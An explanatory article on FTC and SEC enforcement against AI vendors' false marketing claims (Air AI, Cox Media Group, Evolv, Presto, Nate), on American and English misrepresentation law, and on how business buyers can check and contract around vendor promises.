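Most cases end in a settlement, so no judge decides whether the allegations are true. The table shows how five cases stand.

| Company | Product | Outcome | Admitted or proved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air AI | Phone agents and coaching for small businesses | $18 million judgment, of which the owners pay $50,000 (March 2026) | Settled without a trial |
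| Cox Media Group | Targeted advertising for small businesses | $880,000 payment (final in August 2026) | No admission |
| Evolv | Weapons scanners for schools and other venues | Some schools could cancel their contracts (December 2024) | Neither admitted nor denied |
| Presto | Order-taking for drive-through restaurants | Order to stop breaking the law, no fine (January 2025) | Neither admitted nor denied |
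| Nate | Shopping app for consumers | Founder charged with fraud (April 2025) | Allegations only |

### Air AI's replacement for sales staff

Air AI, based in Arizona, sold "conversational AI" that was supposed to make and answer phone calls. In a marketing video, the company claimed that an average sales representative takes 3.2 months to reach full performance and costs $115,000 to replace, while its software had "zero ramp up time", needed "zero management" and worked around the clock.

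The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025) alleges that the phone software often couldn't place a call, book an appointment or record an email address, and that customers had to write an answer in advance for every question a caller might ask. One customer spent months building an agent to discuss a construction company's floor plans. It read out parts of the script not meant to be spoken, hung up on people and invented answers to questions he hadn't prepared for. He decided he couldn't show it to the construction company. The complaint also alleges that some other customers never received the software.

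Air AI charged $15,000 to $30,000 for a package of coaching and software, and up to $100,000 for a licence to resell the software. It also offered what it called the "industry's boldest guarantee", a refund for customers who didn't earn at least double the package's price within six months.

The FTC alleges that Air AI rarely gave refunds. In August 2024 one of its owners told customers by email that the owners were "completely out of cash", but the company kept selling licences. A buyer offered a refund guarantee could ask to pay in stages, as the product meets agreed targets, so that less money is at risk if the vendor can't pay refunds.

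The FTC says Air AI took about $19 million from February 2023 onwards. When it announced the lawsuit, the agency said individual customers had lost as much as $250,000. Under the settlement, the FTC suspended most of the $18 million judgment because the company and its operators couldn't afford it. They must pay $50,000, which is about a quarter of a cent for every dollar customers spent. The settlement also bans them from selling business opportunities.

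### Advertising that claimed to listen

Cox Media Group, an American radio and television company, began selling a service called Active Listening to small businesses in 2023. It claimed that AI could identify likely customers from conversations near their phones, televisions and smart speakers. "It may seem like black magic, but it's not-it's AI," the company wrote on its website. A business could reserve a territory with a 10- or 20-mile radius.

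The FTC's *In the Matter of CMG Media Corporation* alleges that the service used no voice data and that Cox was instead reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup. The FTC says only a fraction of the people on those lists lived near the business that paid. It also says the service would have been illegal even if it had worked as advertised, because nobody had properly consented to being listened to.

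Some customers were sceptical and asked how the service worked, as buyers' guides recommend. Cox's supplier, MindSift, had written answers for Cox to give them. The FTC's *In the Matter of MindSift LLC* quotes one stating that voice made up "40%-50% of behavior volumes we consume". The FTC alleges that the true share was zero. Asking for something they could check might have worked better. For instance, a plumber in Orlando who got a sample of 100 names with postcodes could have seen how many were in Florida.

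Cox said its marketing team had relied on its supplier's materials and withdrew them quickly, according to The Desk's *FTC finalizes settlement with Cox Media over AI-based advertising product* (2026). This affects how much blame Cox deserves, but the FTC doesn't have to prove intent to deceive. MindSift and a related firm, 1010 Digital Works, agreed to pay $25,000 each. That money and Cox's $880,000 are meant to partly refund customers.

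### Evolv's scanners and its "independent" test

Evolv makes walk-through scanners that are supposed to find weapons while ignoring keys and phones. More than 800 American schools had them by November 2024. According to the FTC, Evolv claimed that the scanners would detect all weapons and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors.

The FTC alleged that the scanners missed weapons in several schools while flagging laptops, binders and water bottles. In October 2022 one failed to detect a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student. School officials made the system more sensitive, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. If that means half of the people scanned set off a false alarm, a school with 1,000 pupils would have to search 500 of them every morning.

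As with Epic's sepsis alerts, the results depend on the setting. A vendor could have genuine evidence for both claims, each from a different setting, and still mislead a school that expected both benefits at once. Buyers should ask for the detection rate and the false alarm rate at the same setting.

Evolv also advertised a test by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security, calling it the work of a "fully independent third party". *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) summarises the FTC's allegations that Evolv helped design the experiment, worked with the centre to remove negative findings from the report, and sponsored lunches at the centre's conferences. An outside organisation's name on a report is therefore not enough to show that a test was independent. The buyer also needs to know who designed the test, who paid for it and who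 could change the report.

The settlement, which a judge approved in December 2024, let certain schools out of their multi-year contracts. The FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) excludes schools that had first tried the scanners for at least 30 days, bought 15 or more, or bought more after using them for over 45 days. The likely reason is that these schools had a better chance to see how the product performed before committing.

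According to Evolv (2025), 60 of the 65 customers who could cancel stayed, and four of the 65 bought more scanners. Many schools evidently thought the scanners were worth keeping. Some may also have stayed because they had already trained staff and would not get past payments back. Their decisions are not evidence that the scanners found every weapon or saved 70% of labour costs.

Evolv responded, in SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*, that the agency had challenged old marketing materials and not the product's "core efficacy". Evolv is right that the order restricts what it may claim and leaves it free to sell the scanners. But the FTC's case against the marketing relied largely on weapons the scanners had missed.

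### People doing the software's work

Presto sold Presto Voice, a system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, investigated what the company told investors about it. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), Presto claimed in five official filings between October 2022 and May 2023 that the system eliminated human order taking.

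Before September 2022, the only systems Presto had installed ran on another company's technology, though Presto called it "our technology". In the first version of Presto's own technology, software turned the driver's speech into text, and workers, mostly in the Philippines and India, read the text and entered every order. A more advanced version, which Presto began to pilot in June 2023, still needed a person about 70% of the time.

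Presto also reported a "non-intervention" rate above 95%, but it counted only interventions by the restaurant's staff. If workers abroad typed in all of 100 orders and restaurant staff stepped in on five, the rate would be 95%, even though the software had completed no orders by itself. Presto's executives knew that the term could mislead. In January 2023 one of them objected that the company was advertising its accuracy without disclosing that "AI is doing NONE of the work".

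A vendor that pays a person to handle each order may have to raise its prices later, and its service depends on having enough workers at lunchtime. These risks matter even if a restaurant doesn't mind who enters an order as long as the order and price are right. To find out how much a vendor relies on people, a restaurant can ask what share of orders are handled with no human involvement, including by employees of the vendor or its contractors.

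The SEC's job is to protect investors, so the case did not decide whether Presto had misled restaurants. Presto agreed to the SEC's published findings only for the purposes of the settlement. The SEC imposed no fine after considering the company's cooperation and poor finances, according to The D&O Diary, a legal blog.

Nate promised that its app would complete purchases on any shopping website with one tap. In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that founder Albert Saniger raised more than $40 million partly by claiming that AI did this without human help. Prosecutors say the true automation rate was "effectively zero" and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand. Saniger is presumed innocent.

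Nate's customers were consumers, but the case matters to business buyers because its investors had asked the right question, which was how much of the app was automated. According to prosecutors, Saniger repeatedly assured investors during their checks that the app was automated except in unusual cases. He also restricted access to the screen showing the automation rate and called the data a "trade secret". If professional investors with millions of dollars at stake couldn't get the true figure, a shop owner is unlikely to get it by asking. Fortune (2025) notes that The Information, a technology news site, had reported in 2022 that Nate used human labour, so a news search would have been more useful than the founder's answers.

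### What American law requires

The FTC accused Cox of making false claims, but it can also act against unsubstantiated ones. IntelliVision, a maker of facial recognition software, claimed to have one of the highest accuracy rates available. According to Akin Gump's *FTC Continues Efforts Against Deceptive AI Practices*, the FTC alleged in December 2024 that the company lacked evidence for this, and IntelliVision agreed to a consent order. Workado's settlement also concerned evidence the company should have had before it advertised.

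The order against Evolv defines the evidence the company must have before it makes a claim about performance. Qualified people must have carried out and assessed the tests objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. The evidence must also be sufficient when considered alongside everything else known about the question, so the company can't rely on a favorable test and ignore unfavorable ones.

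The FTC can't always get buyers' money back. The Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that one of the agency's main powers to sue covers only present and future violations, as Ferguson explains. The FTC used that power against Evolv, so the schools could stop future payments but got no refunds. The agency could also sue Air AI under rules on telemarketing and business opportunities, which allow it to seek money for customers. An ordinary software purchase may fall outside those rules.

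Commissioner Holyoak supported the case against Evolv but argued that even a right to cancel went too far, since the schools' contracts didn't include one. Ferguson disagreed because the order only stopped Evolv from enforcing contracts it had allegedly won by misleading the schools. He also pointed out that, under long-established American contract law, buyers misled about something important can cancel and seek repayment even if the contract doesn't give them that right. Buyers who do this without the FTC's help have to prove the deception and pay a lawyer.

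### English law and the small print

Under English law, a false statement of fact that leads someone to sign a contract is a misrepresentation. "This will transform your business" is usually too vague to count, but "our customers' bills fell by 30% last year" is a statement of fact. The seller commits fraud if it knows the statement is false or doesn't care whether it is true. Even if the seller believed the statement, the Misrepresentation Act 1967 makes it liable unless it can show that it had reasonable grounds for that belief. The buyer may be able to cancel the contract, claim compensation, or both.

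Vendors' contracts often limit these rights. A typical contract states that the written document is the entire agreement, that the buyer has not relied on anything a salesperson said, and that the vendor will never owe more than a year's fees. Suppose a firm pays £20,000 a year for a chatbot that a salesperson promised would settle 80% of enquiries. It settles 30%, and the firm spends £60,000 on temporary staff. The firm gets nothing if the contract successfully excludes the salesperson's promise, and recovers £20,000 of the £60,000 if only the cap applies.

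English courts can reject such terms as unreasonable, but they are more willing to enforce them between businesses than against consumers. The law firm CMS writes in *LLM let you down?* that claims against software vendors are notoriously difficult and rarely reach court, often because the contract lets the customer recover too little. Vendors have some good reasons for these terms. A company can't monitor every sales call, and a £20,000 product would cost much more if its maker had to cover any loss a customer suffered.

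A contract can't exclude liability for fraud. In 2010 an English court found that EDS, a technology company, had lied to the broadcaster Sky about how long a customer-service system would take to build. The contract capped EDS's liability at £30 million, but the cap did not apply to fraud, and EDS's owner later settled for £318 million. To prove fraud, a buyer has to show what the seller knew. The best evidence is something like the Presto executive's message, which a customer would normally see only after suing.

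The law firm CMS expects buyers of AI to argue that vendors implied false things. For example, a vendor that demonstrates a research tool without mentioning invented sources might imply that it knows of no such problem. Investors have tried similar arguments over complex financial products, but one group lost at trial in a 2023 case against Credit Suisse. It is too early to tell whether the argument will work for AI, and CMS stands to gain from predicting new kinds of lawsuit.

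A buyer can avoid much of this uncertainty by having the promise written into the contract. The firm with the chatbot could ask for the right to end the contract, with a refund for the unused months, if the chatbot settles fewer than 60% of enquiries in any three-month period. A vendor may have a fair reason to refuse, such as not having seen the firm's enquiries. It could still agree to a one-month contract so that both sides can see how many the chatbot settles.

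### American policy in 2026

In 2024 the FTC pursued AI companies that had allegedly made false promises, such as DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". It also pursued companies selling AI tools that, in its words, could "turbocharge deception" by other people. The agency has since retreated from the second kind of case.

The FTC's change in approach followed the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which told the agency to review past cases and try to undo any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The main result, described in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026), was that the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr in December 2025. Rytr sold a writing tool that could produce customer reviews, and the order, part of an earlier settlement, had barred it from offering that service because people might use it to post fake reviews.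 The FTC reasoned that Rytr had not deceived anyone itself and had no reason to know that its users would.

The FTC still holds that a company can be responsible for helping others deceive, and in 2026 it used the same legal theory against MindSift as it had against Rytr. MindSift allegedly wrote the false statements that Cox passed on to its customers, whereas Rytr sold a general tool that people could use honestly or dishonestly. The agency also completed its case against Workado and settled with Air AI under the new policy. A lawyer quoted by CFO Dive concludes that the Rytr decision does not permit false or deceptive claims.

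On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on accuracy. According to DiResta, the agency believes AI companies have led people to expect the most accurate answers the technology and budget allow. A company may therefore deceive its customers if it secretly designs a system to put another aim first, for example by building a purchasing assistant that favours suppliers who pay the company. It could avoid this by disclosing the aim clearly, and not in fine print.

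Under the proposal, misrepresenting how often wrong answers occur can be a violation, but a wrong answer by itself is not. This would suit business buyers well. Every vendor of language AI will have some errors to report, and the proposal would let vendors admit them safely while making it risky to advertise "virtually error-free" products without measurements. It may be harder to apply to questions whose accurate answer is disputed.

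The main argument for restraint is that most AI tools have both good and bad uses, and their makers can't control every customer. In his dissent from the original Rytr order, Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, warned that punishing a tool for its possible misuse "threatens to turn honest innovators into lawbreakers". Interviews about the GovAI FactSheet suggested that legal risk can also make vendors share less information. A small company with a good product may be unable to afford the kind of study a large one can.

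However, honest vendors lose sales when their rivals can invent results, as Akerlof's model predicts. When the FTC sued Air AI, Christopher Mufarrige, who runs its consumer protection bureau, said that false promises "undermine legitimate business's adoption of AI". Substantiating a claim also costs less than it may seem, since the FTC takes the cost of testing into account. A small vendor can test its software on 200 invoices and advertise exactly that result.

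The argument for restraint is convincing for tools like Rytr's but much weaker for false sales claims. The commissioners seem to agree, since all five voted to bring the Evolv case and Ferguson supported it in full. Late enforcement is a more serious problem for buyers. By the time the FTC sued Air AI, the company had been selling for two and a half years and its customers' money was gone.
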